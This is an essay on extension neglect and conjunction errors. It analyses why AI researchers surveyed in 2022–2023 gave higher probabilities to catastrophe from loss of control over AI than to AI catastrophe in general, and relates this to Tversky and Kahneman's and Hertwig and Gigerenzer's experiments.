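# Extension neglect and conjunction errors in estimates of catastrophic risk

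## The AI survey questions and the rules of probability they test

Extension neglect is the tendency to judge an event by a typical example of it and to give too little weight to how much the event's description covers. A related mistake, the conjunction error, is rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Both matter for estimates of catastrophic risk. There are no past human extinctions to count, so the estimates come from asking people for their probabilities, which is called elicitation, and the answers can depend on how a question describes the event.

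*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016, and compares its results with those from 2022. In both years, researchers gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disempowerment of humanity. Other researchers in the same survey answered a question about the same catastrophe resulting from loss of control over AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so the narrower event received twice the probability of the broader event that contains it. In 2023, a further group answered a question about catastrophe "within the next 100 years", and their median was 5%, the same as for the question with no time limit.

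### Wording and results

All three questions open with "What probability do you put on" and then name a cause, which is "future AI advances" in the broad question and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control question. Both then continue with "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 100-year question adds the time limit to the end of the broad question. Respondents wrote in their own number rather than choosing from a list.

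| Question | Year | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Broad | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 10% | 29 points |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 19.9 points |

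The means are far above the medians because a minority of very high answers raises the mean without changing the median. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. A range of 19 points with a median of 5% could mean, for example, that a quarter of people said 1% or less and another quarter said 20% or more. Researchers therefore disagreed with one another much more than the median answers differed between versions of the question.

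Even so, the control question has the higher mean and median in both years. In this reversal, the means differed by 4.8 percentage points in 2022 and 3.2 in 2023. The pattern also appears in the share of people who gave a probability of at least 10%, which ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions in 2023. The 51.4% must be for the control question, because that is the only version on which at least half of respondents answered 10% or higher. Gaps of this size could be due to chance, especially in 2022, when about 150 people received each version.

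Grace and colleagues called the answers "mostly consistent" because every median was either 5% or 10%. That is a fair description of their rough magnitude, but it leaves out their order, which is what probability theory constrains.

Other work has since used the broad question as a point of comparison. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted it for an audience at Harvard University and compared the audience's mean answer before the event, 50.5%, with the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. If the comparison had used the control question, the researchers' median would have been twice as high.

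### Who answered

For the 2023 edition, Grace and colleagues tried to find addresses for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. The 2022 edition had gone to a random half of the people who published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 of them responded. The opinions of the 2023 respondents from those two conferences closely resembled those of the full 2023 sample, so the wider recruitment probably had little effect on the comparison between the two editions.

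Each person saw only one of the three questions, chosen at random. Psychologists call this a between-subjects design, as opposed to a within-subjects design, in which the same people answer every version. In 2023, about half of the respondents received the broad question and about a quarter received each of the others.

A common objection to the survey is that researchers who worry about AI may have been keener to take part, which would inflate the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader for the project that runs it, gives reasons to doubt a large effect. The invitation did not mention risk, only 10.3% of respondents described the social impact of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, and the median among people who had given the subject little or very little thought was still 5%. Even a heavily skewed sample would not by itself produce the reversal. Because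 the groups were drawn at random, worried researchers would have landed in all three at about the same rate, raising the answers to both the broad question and the control question.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition of the survey, the fourth in the series. The reversal described here is based on the 2022 and 2023 editions.

### Extension and monotonicity

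The extension of a description is the set of possible outcomes it covers. Adding a condition can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it. "A car accident in France" covers fewer outcomes than "a car accident", and "a car accident in France in winter" covers fewer still.

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures. In 80 of them, AI advances cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. These 80 futures are the extension of the broad question, so its probability is 8%. In 50 of the 80, the catastrophe happens because people cannot control the AI systems they have built. In the other 30, the systems do what their operators want, and the operators use them to kill or subjugate everybody else. The control question covers only the 50, so its probability is 5%. If the catastrophe happens within 100 years in 60 of the 80 futures and later in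 the other 20, the probability for the 100-year question is 6%.

Other numbers would also work if they keep the same structure. Every future counted under the control question or the 100-year question is also counted under the broad question. The control question and the 100-year question overlap, but neither contains the other, because people might lose control of AI three centuries from now or misuse a controllable system next decade. The rules of probability therefore don't determine which of those two should get the higher answer.

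Monotonicity is the rule that an event cannot be more probable than a broader event containing it. In symbols, if every outcome in A is also in B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). The rule applies regardless of how AI works or how dangerous it is. A person who thinks that loss of control is the only realistic route to catastrophe can consistently give the control question and the broad question the same probability. But anyone who accepts that loss of control is a way for AI advances to cause a catastrophe cannot consistently give the control question a higher probability than the broad one.

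Equal answers are also permitted for the 100-year question, so the two medians of 5% do not break monotonicity. The means (14.4% with the time limit, 16.2% without) are in the permitted order. Taken at face value, equal answers imply that practically all of the risk falls within the next hundred years. Some people hold roughly that view. In the comments on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader thought it "far-fetched" that much of the risk lay more than a century away, while granting that it was logically possible. The 100-year result therefore leaves open how strongly people respond to time spans, but it does not break a rule of probability, as the reversal does if it is real.

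### Additivity and coherence

Additivity is the rule that if A and D cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities: P(A or D) = P(A) + P(D). In the invented example, catastrophe through loss of control has a probability of 5% and catastrophe through AI that people control has a probability of 3%. Together they make up the 8% for AI catastrophe as a whole.

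People can violate additivity while respecting monotonicity. Someone might assign a probability of 6% to catastrophe through loss of control, 5% to all other kinds of AI catastrophe, and 8% to AI catastrophe in general. Neither part exceeds the whole, so monotonicity holds, but the parts sum to 11%, which violates additivity. Psychologists have often observed this pattern, called subadditivity, and it is a milder error than the reversal. The person could correct this by raising the 8% or lowering the estimates for the parts.

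If two answers violate monotonicity, no answer to a third question can make them consistent. For example, if someone puts 5% on AI catastrophe in general and 10% on catastrophe through loss of control, all other kinds of AI catastrophe would need a combined probability of minus 5%, which is impossible. Additivity requires the probability of the whole to equal the probability of the part plus the probability of the rest. Since the rest cannot be negative, anyone who obeys additivity also obeys monotonicity. The reverse does not hold, because answers of 6% and 5% for the two parts and 8% for the whole satisfy monotonicity but violate additivity.

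A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows all the rules, which require that no value is negative, that everything that could happen totals 100%, and that additivity holds. Coherence is a weaker quality than accuracy. A person who answers 0.1% to the control question and 0.2% to the broad question and a person who answers 40% and 60% are both coherent on those two questions, but they cannot both be right about the future. Incoherence does prove that at least one answer is wrong. If someone gives the broad event 5% and the control event 10%, one or both numbers must be mistaken, but the rules alone are not enough to determine which.

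A respondent's answers to one survey question can sum to 100% and still fit poorly with their answers to another, so coherence has to be checked across questions as well as within them. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean 9%. That mean is well below the 16.2% for the broad question, although most people would count extinction or permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, since a respondent may think that some forms of disempowerment would be tolerable, or that AI could cause a catastrophe before it outperforms people at everything.

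### What answers from separate groups can reveal

The median answer was 5% in the group that saw the broad question and 10% in the group that saw the control question. No respondent saw both, so the reversal is between the medians of two groups. Monotonicity is a rule for one person's probabilities, and applying it to group medians requires a short argument.

The median for the broad question is 5%, so at least half of all researchers would answer it with 5% or less. If no researcher would give the control question a higher number than the broad question, those same people would also answer the control question with 5% or less, and its median could not be above 5%. The random draw makes each group a fair sample of the same pool, so a true median of 10% on the control question would mean that some researchers would give it a higher number than the broad question. This argument assumes that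 the difference is more than sampling error and that people read the two questions as nested. The data cannot show which researchers would contradict themselves, or whether they would still do so with both questions in front of them.

Additivity does not carry over to medians in this way. For example, three people might give probabilities of 1%, 2% and 9% for catastrophe through loss of control and, in the same order, 9%, 2% and 1% for every other kind of AI catastrophe. Each person's probabilities are coherent and add up to 10%, 4% and 10% for the whole. Yet the median for each part is 2%, while the median for the whole is 10%. The means do add up (4%, 4% and 8%), so a test of additivity between groups has to use means. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI does not allow such a test for the reversal, because none of its three questions covers AI catastrophe without loss of control, so the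 reversal bears only on monotonicity.

AI Impacts applies monotonicity to groups when it interprets its survey results. It argues that if the median is 5% for the next 100 years, it is presumably at least 5% for all time, and it combines the three versions of the question into a general finding of "at least 5%". The same reasoning applied to the control question implies at least 10% for AI catastrophe in general, but the researchers asked directly about AI catastrophe in general gave 5%. Both figures are consistent with the cautious conclusion of "at least 5%". However, inferring the answer to a broad question from the answer to a narrow one is safe only to the extent that the answers follow monotonicity, and here they appear not to.

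Elsewhere in the 2023 survey, individual respondents broke monotonicity. About half of the respondents estimated the probability that AI would reach various milestones within 10, 20 and 50 years. The longer periods contain the shorter ones, so the probabilities should rise or stay level. Grace and colleagues report that 196 participants, about 7% of the full sample, gave lower probabilities for longer periods. The surveyors treated these answers as errors and deleted them. Seven of the 196 had also given figures that summed to 100%, perhaps because they thought the periods were separate and the total had to be divided among them. Some violations may therefore come from misreading the form and reveal little about what a person believes. The surveyors could find the faulty milestone answers because each person gave all three probabilities, but any similar mistakes on the extinction questions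 remain in the data.

### The forecasting tournament and the expert panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 also provides evidence on how people estimate these risks. It brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments, and 80 experts (one post by an organiser swaps the two numbers). They forecast the chances of several kinds of catastrophe, exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their forecasts. Each person answered about several dates and causes, so researchers can check whether an individual's forecasts are coherent.

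The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include computer scientists, economists, and people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that the institute surveys the same panel repeatedly to track how each member's beliefs change. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by contrast, changes between editions may reflect differences in who replied.

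## How much of the reversal is due to chance, rounding and wording

The reversal could be due to chance in which respondents received which question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the page that first presented the result, offers noise or a habit of judging events by how typical they seem as possible explanations. It adds that there is "no logical requirement" for answers from different random groups to cohere. The published means and standard deviations are enough to test how much of the result noise can explain.

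### Testing the difference in means

Two random groups will give slightly different mean answers even to identical questions. The standard error of the difference measures how large such accidental gaps typically are. It grows with the spread of the answers (the standard deviation, s) and shrinks with the number of people (n):

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the broad question and 661 answered the control question. The standard deviations of their answers were 23 and 26 points, so the standard error of the difference between the means is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) = 1.19 points. The control question's mean was 3.2 points higher, which is 3.2 / 1.19 = 2.7 standard errors (the z-score). If the two questions were equivalent, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about 0.7% of surveys.

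The same calculation for the other comparisons gives weaker results:

| Comparison | Year | Difference in means | Standard error | z | Chance of a gap this large if the questions were equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control minus broad | 2023 | +3.2 points | 1.19 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Control minus broad | 2022 | +4.8 points | 2.74 | 1.75 | 8% |
| 100-year minus broad | 2023 | −1.8 points | 1.07 | −1.7 | 9% |

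The 2022 gap is larger but less certain, because only about 150 people answered each version, and on its own it would not rule out chance. However, AI Impacts remarked on the reversal in 2022, before the larger survey, so the 2023 result repeats a known pattern and was not picked out of a large table afterwards. Averaging the two years, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a difference of 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 600 surveys.

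Combining the years requires some caution because a few researchers may have taken part in both. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also lists changes to the order and flow of the questions. These make it harder to compare 2022 with 2023, but they matter less here because each difference is between groups that answered in the same year.

The response counts show no sign that one version of the question put certain people off answering, which is another possible explanation for the reversal. Of the 2,637 people who answered one of the three versions in 2023, 50.1% answered the broad question, 25.1% the control question and 24.8% the 100-year question, very close to a half and two quarters. Grace and colleagues discarded only two answers to these questions, both outside the 0–100 range.

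The reversal in the means is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The 2023 difference is about an eighth of the typical spread of answers, and the data are compatible with a true difference of about 1 to 5.5 points.

### Why the median doubled

A difference of 3.2 points in the mean sounds much smaller than a doubling of the median from 5% to 10%. The doubling comes from rounding. People who write in a probability tend to choose numbers such as 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50, so the median usually jumps from one round number to the next.

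AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* pointed out that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. In the published version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues report that 47% of people who received the broad question answered 10% or more, compared with 51% for the control question. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so it was 5% in the broad group, where slightly fewer than half answered 10% or more, and 10% in the control group, where slightly more than half did.

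The difference between the two medians depends on very few respondents. In the control group, about 340 of the 661 respondents answered 10% or more. If ten of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%, while the mean would have fallen by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the broad group, the median would have doubled if about 40 of the 1,321 respondents had raised their answers to 10%.

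The order of the medians is therefore poor evidence by itself. Suppose the two questions were equivalent and exactly half of all researchers would answer either one with 10% or more. Each group's median would then be equally likely to be 10% or lower, and the control question would have the higher median in a quarter of surveys. Two surveys would both show the reversal one time in 16. The evidence against chance depends on the means, which use the size of every answer.

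Rounding has the opposite effect on the 100-year question, where it hides a shift in the answers. Only 41% of people answered 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broad question. That shift is bigger than the one between the broad question and the control question, and chance would produce it in only one or two surveys out of 100. The median still stayed at 5% because both shares are below half, so the unchanged median does not show that people ignored the time limit. The mean also moved in the right direction, although it may not have moved far enough.

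The reversal also appears away from the divide, among the more worried half of researchers. The interquartile range is the upper quartile minus the lower quartile, and the lower quartile cannot be above the median. For the broad question, with a median of 5%, the lower quartile is between 0% and 5%, so a range of 19 points puts the upper quartile between 19% and 24%. For the control question, with a median of 10%, the lower quartile is between 0% and 10%, so a range of 29 points puts the upper quartile between 29% and 39%. The 2022 figures give the same limits. The upper quartile was therefore at least five points higher for the control question, although rounding may exaggerate this gap too, perhaps by turning a small shift into a jump from 20% to 30%.

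### What a difference between random groups proves

The groups are random samples of the same pool of researchers, so if chance is unlikely to explain the gap, some researchers would probably give the control question a higher probability than the broad one if asked both. This is true even though, as AI Impacts correctly notes, one person's answer of 5% is consistent with another person's answer of 10%.

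The survey does not show how many researchers would give a higher probability for the control question than for the broad one. If none would, the share of answers at 10% or above could not be larger for the control question. It was about four points larger, with a standard error of 2.4 points, so a reversal among about 4% of researchers would be enough to explain this gap. The data would also fit a small upward shift among nearly all researchers.

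The survey also does not show that any individual contradicted themselves. A researcher who wrote 10% for the control question might have written 12% for the broad question if they had seen the two together. Someone who received only the broad question may not have thought about loss of control, and might have raised their answer if somebody had mentioned it. Their answers would depend on what the question brings to mind, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the numbers, but is different from holding two conflicting beliefs.

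But if people did not read the two questions as nested, their estimates may be coherent answers to questions the surveyors did not intend to ask.

### Readings that would make the answers coherent

Wording had a far larger effect elsewhere in the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the later date is hard to justify.

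Grace and colleagues do not know what caused this gap, but they list several reasons people may have understood the questions differently. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some people may also have thought it was about when employers would adopt the machines, despite an instruction to consider only feasibility. Changes in wording do not always matter, though. When the surveyors added another example to their definition of AI safety research, they detected no difference in how much priority people wanted it to have.

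To try to catch misunderstandings, AI Impacts has trial respondents say aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. This should reveal gross confusion but could miss subtler differences in how people read the questions.

#### Loss of control taken as given

The control question asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe. The surveyors want the probability that people will be unable to control AI and that this will cause a catastrophe. But the phrase can also be read as taking the inability as given. Respondents who read it that way would estimate a conditional probability, which is the probability that the inability would cause a catastrophe if it occurred.

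The two can be far apart. If L stands for loss of control and C for a catastrophe resulting from it, then

P(L and C) = P(L) × P(C given L)

For example, someone might put 20% on loss of control and 40% on catastrophe if control is lost. Their probability of a catastrophe through loss of control is then 20% × 40% = 8%. If they add 2% for other kinds of AI catastrophe, they should answer 10% to the broad question and 8% to the control question. But if they take loss of control as given, they will answer 40% to the control question.

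Only a minority would have to read the control question this way to produce the observed mean of 19.4%, because the conditional answer can be so much higher. Suppose their mean answer was 50% and everyone else's was 16.2%, which is the broad question's mean and so the highest that coherence allows. About one respondent in ten would then have to read the question conditionally. If everyone else's mean was 12%, which leaves some room for other causes, the proportion would be about one in five.

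It is much less plausible that everybody read the question this way. If they did, researchers give catastrophe an average probability of only 19.4% even if people cannot control advanced AI. For loss of control to account for three quarters of the 16.2% on the broad question, they would have to consider loss of control about 63% likely (a rough figure, because the average of a product is not generally the product of the averages). The alternative is that researchers expect most AI catastrophes to involve systems that people can control. The published data cannot exclude either view, but neither is needed if only a minority read the question as conditional. A minority giving high numbers would also raise the upper part of the distribution, which is the pattern in the quartiles.

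#### Human failure left out of the broad question

Someone might instead read the broad question too narrowly. They could take "future AI advances causing" a catastrophe to mean that the technology itself is to blame, and "human inability to control" it to mean that people are. They would then not count failures of control under the broad question. The two questions would be about separate events, and either could be more probable.

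This reading can be tested against another question in the survey. If the events are entirely separate, the mean probability of AI catastrophe of every kind would be the sum of the two means, which is 16.2% + 19.4% = 35.6% in 2023 and 36.2% in 2022. But the question about long-run outcomes covers bad outcomes whatever their cause, and the mean for "extremely bad" ones was 9% in 2023 and 14% in 2022. People answered that question on the assumption that machines will outperform them at everything, which should, if anything, have raised the figure.

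The questions differ, and dividing 100% among five outcomes may itself lower the figure for the worst one. Even so, 36% is hard to reconcile with 9%, which is strong evidence against the idea that most respondents left human failure out of the broad question, though some may have. The survey's anonymised answers are public, and each person answered both the long-run question and one of the three extinction questions, so researchers could look for such people by comparing their two answers.

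#### Disempowerment understood as loss of control

All three questions cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. One could argue that permanently losing control of the most powerful systems on Earth is itself disempowerment. If so, the wording about what the inability causes adds almost nothing, and the control question is close to a question about how likely people are to lose control of AI for good.

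AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how respondents divide their probability between literal extinction and disempowerment. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. AI Impacts also suggests that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

People who work on these risks also disagree about what "disempowerment" means. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked those attending for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers. One respondent took disempowerment to mean that humanity has lost control and that hardly any human values survive. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even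 if it contained no present-day humans. A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Someone else wondered how much control most people have over their lives today. The group was small and unusually interested in the subject, and its question did not include the words "similarly" and "severe". The answers show that people use the term in several ways, but not how common each meaning is among AI researchers in general.

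A broad definition of disempowerment cannot explain the reversal if people apply it to both questions, which use the same phrase. Anyone who counts permanent loss of control as disempowerment should also count it under the broad question, because it results from AI advances. Their answer to the control question could then equal their answer to the broad question, but not exceed it.

This explanation works only if the wording of the cause changes how people understand the outcome. Someone who receives the broad question might notice "extinction" and picture everyone dead. Someone who receives the control question has just read about an inability to control AI, so they might focus on "disempowerment" and picture humans who are alive but no longer in charge. Both answers would be coherent, but they would be estimates of different outcomes. The published figures cannot rule this out, because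 the surveyors did not ask for separate probabilities of extinction and disempowerment.

A minority of people misreading the questions could account for the whole difference in means. So could an error of judgement, in which people understand both questions and still find the more specific catastrophe more likely. The two would look the same in the group averages.

### A second case, with different samples

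A similar pattern appeared among people who specialise in AI risk. In May 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that too little technical research on AI safety would leave the future drastically less valuable than it might have been. The other asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

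A survey of 75 people from a similar community, conducted the year before, had asked about existential catastrophe due to AI in general. This means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so its answers should have been at least as high as those for either specific cause. They were lower:

| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
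|---|---|---|---|
| Too little technical safety research (2021) | 44 | about 30% | 20% |
| AI systems not doing what their deployers intended (2021) | 44 | about 40% | 30% |
| Existential catastrophe due to AI, any cause (2020) | 75 | 23% | 10% |

The largest difference in means is 17 points, several times the gap among AI researchers. But the surveys did not randomly assign people to the questions, and the two groups differed in relevant ways. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the 2021 survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. Those five gave a mean answer of 80% to the question about deployers' intentions. Another 17 people in the 2021 survey named no employer, and some of them may also have worked at MIRI. Excluding the five MIRI staff and these 17 leaves 22 people, with a mean of 28% and a median of 26%.

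That reduces the difference in means from 17 points to 5. If answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of around 20 points, the standard error of the difference between groups of 22 and 75 people would also be about 5 points, so chance could easily produce the remaining difference. The medians are still far apart, at 26% and 10%. Part of that gap may come from the answer format, since respondents in the earlier survey chose from a list that contained many low probabilities, while those in the 2021 survey could write in any number.

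The questions also differed in wording. One respondent complained that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been could equally describe a wonderful future that falls short of a better one or the destruction of the world. Another had put 50% on AI systems failing to do what their deployers intended, but noted that this included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. On a narrower reading, that person's answer would have been about 15%. The supposedly specific question may therefore have covered outcomes that the general one left out, and if so, a higher answer to it would not violate the rules of probability.

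## Why a more detailed event can seem more likely

In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the reversal might come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging events by how typical they seem. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed the idea and used it to explain violations of monotonicity in dozens of problems they gave to more than 3,000 people.

### From description to story to number

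Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, argued that people rarely estimate a probability by working through all the ways an event could happen. Instead, the description calls up a mental model, such as a stereotype of a person or a story about how one thing leads to another. People then judge, quickly and often without meaning to, how well the event fits the model or how strongly the cause would produce the effect. This judgment shapes the probability they report. Some people deliberately use fit as a guide to probability, some are anchored by it, and others don't notice that the two are different.

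When people judge how likely an event is by how well its description fits their mental model, they ignore extension. An added detail can make the event seem more likely by improving the fit, even though it cannot make the event more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. The error therefore depended on how well feminism matched the description.

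Even in questions without a sketch of a person, such as the AI questions, a detail can make an event seem more likely by supplying a cause or motive. In one problem, students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. One group's list said he had killed an employee. The other group's list said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% in the second. But the shorter statement must be at least as likely, because it covers killings for any motive, including revenge and self-defence.

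A further experiment shows that people make the error more often when the two facts are linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second option. They then asked 90 other students a version in which one man had the heart attack and a different, unrelated man was over 55. The error rate fell to 29%, although each fact was as probable as before.

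Tversky and Kahneman argued that adding a cause to an event is especially likely to mislead people, because they find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur. This resembles the conditional reading of the control question, but it can happen without anyone misreading the question. In a related problem, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Those who made this error put the combination at 45% on average. A new group, asked directly what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, said 59%. If the students who made the error had simply answered that conditional question, their average should also have been close to 59%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that these students had raised their estimates towards the conditional figure but had not substituted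 it for the combination.

### The invasion of Poland and the California flood

Two of the 1983 paper's experiments closely resemble a survey about catastrophic risk. Both used a between-subjects design with questions about rare future events, and in both the narrower version of the event added a possible cause.

The first experiment took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Its 115 participants were mostly professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year, and gave an average of 0.47%.

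The second problem involved 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Half estimated the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of a California earthquake that year causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. A third problem, about oil, had the same design.

| Broader event | Average | With the added cause | Average | Ratio |
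|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland, and suspension | 0.47% | 3.4 |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices, and the fall | 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 | 2.2% | California earthquake causes such a flood | 3.1% | 1.4 |

These averages are geometric means, so a few very high answers affect them less than they would affect ordinary means. All three differences were statistically significant. Respondents chose from nine categories running from "less than .01%" to "50% or more", so the exact sizes of the differences depend partly on that scale.

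The control question is the closest in structure to the earthquake question. The broad question already names a cause, "future AI advances", and the control question replaces it with a narrower one that "causes" the same outcome. Someone answering the broad question has to think of ways AI could bring about a catastrophe, while the control question provides the outline of a story in which people build powerful systems, cannot control them, and lose everything. If people let how convincing they find that story guide their estimates, the control question will get higher answers.

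Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a cause tends to raise estimates when it explains the event well, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not immediately come to mind anyway. They suspected that the oil effect was smaller than the Polish one because a large drop in oil consumption already makes people think of higher prices. Loss of control clearly meets the first condition and, for many researchers, the second. It is doubtful that it meets the third, because it is one of the best-known ways that AI might cause a catastrophe. We would therefore expect a modest reversal, such as the gap of 3.2 percentage points between the 2023 means. Mentioning a less familiar route to catastrophe might produce a larger reversal.

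Tversky and Kahneman wrote their problems to bring out errors, and they warned that their results do not show how common such errors are. Their experiments show that adding a plausible cause to an event can lead people to rate it as more likely than the same event without the cause, but an arbitrary pair of questions about AI will not necessarily have this effect.

### Whether expertise helps

In the 1983 experiments, neither knowing the subject nor having studied probability kept people from judging the more detailed event more likely, unless they could easily see that one event contained the other. AI researchers know a great deal about AI, and most have studied probability, so they may make the same error.

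Tversky and Kahneman tested whether knowledge of a subject prevents conjunction errors by questioning 103 specialists in internal medicine. In one problem, the physicians ranked how likely a woman with a blood clot in her lungs was to have various symptoms. Partial paralysis is very unusual with this condition, while shortness of breath is typical. The physicians tended to rank the two together as more likely than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of answers made this error, even though both options were on the same list. When physicians saw only one of the two options, the combination still ranked higher on average.

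Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken "partial paralysis" to mean that symptom alone, which could have justified their answers. Sixty said they had assumed it was one symptom among several. In a separate discussion, 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, recognised their errors and did not defend them. Most were surprised and dismayed.

Training in statistics made almost no difference to the error rate when Linda's two descriptions appeared in a list of eight. The rate was 89% among students with no background in statistics, 90% among graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course, and 85% among doctoral students in decision science. The last group had only 32 members, but they had been trained in this kind of reasoning.

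Training did help when the two descriptions appeared without the other six. On a nine-point scale of likelihood, 82% of undergraduates rated the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, compared with 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. The training seems to have helped them recognise when the rule applied, without changing their first impression of Linda.

Respondents to the AI survey could not compare the questions, because each saw only one. To avoid the error, a researcher would have had to think of narrower catastrophes without prompting and check that none seemed more likely than the one in the question. Tversky and Kahneman noted that this is very hard even for a sophisticated judge. The reversal is therefore weak evidence about how well AI researchers understand probability.

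### What people take the words to mean

Some psychologists think that many apparent errors are sensible answers to a different question. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) pointed out that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by the evidence", and argued that the Linda problem encourages people to choose one of these. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. The sketch of Linda would be irrelevant to the comparison if "probability" had its mathematical meaning, so people look for a meaning that makes it relevant.

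To test this, they asked 18 students in Munich to solve the Linda problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common explanation was "possibility". In another experiment, students first rated how typical Linda was of each category, which gave her description a purpose. The error rate on the probability question fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who were thinking aloud.

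Asking for frequencies had a larger effect. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many feminist bank tellers, between 0% and 13% of people broke the conjunction rule. Part of this improvement came from asking for numbers instead of rankings, which alone reduced errors by about 30 percentage points in the studies they reviewed.

Like the version of the problem that produces fewer errors, the AI survey asks for numbers. It also contains no sketch that would be irrelevant if "probability" had its mathematical meaning. A respondent might still take the word to mean plausibility, but because it appears in both questions, that reading could produce a reversal only if catastrophe through loss of control seemed more plausible than AI catastrophe in general. Here the conversational account and Tversky and Kahneman's both describe someone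 who responds to how convincing a story is, but they differ on whether that person has made a mistake.

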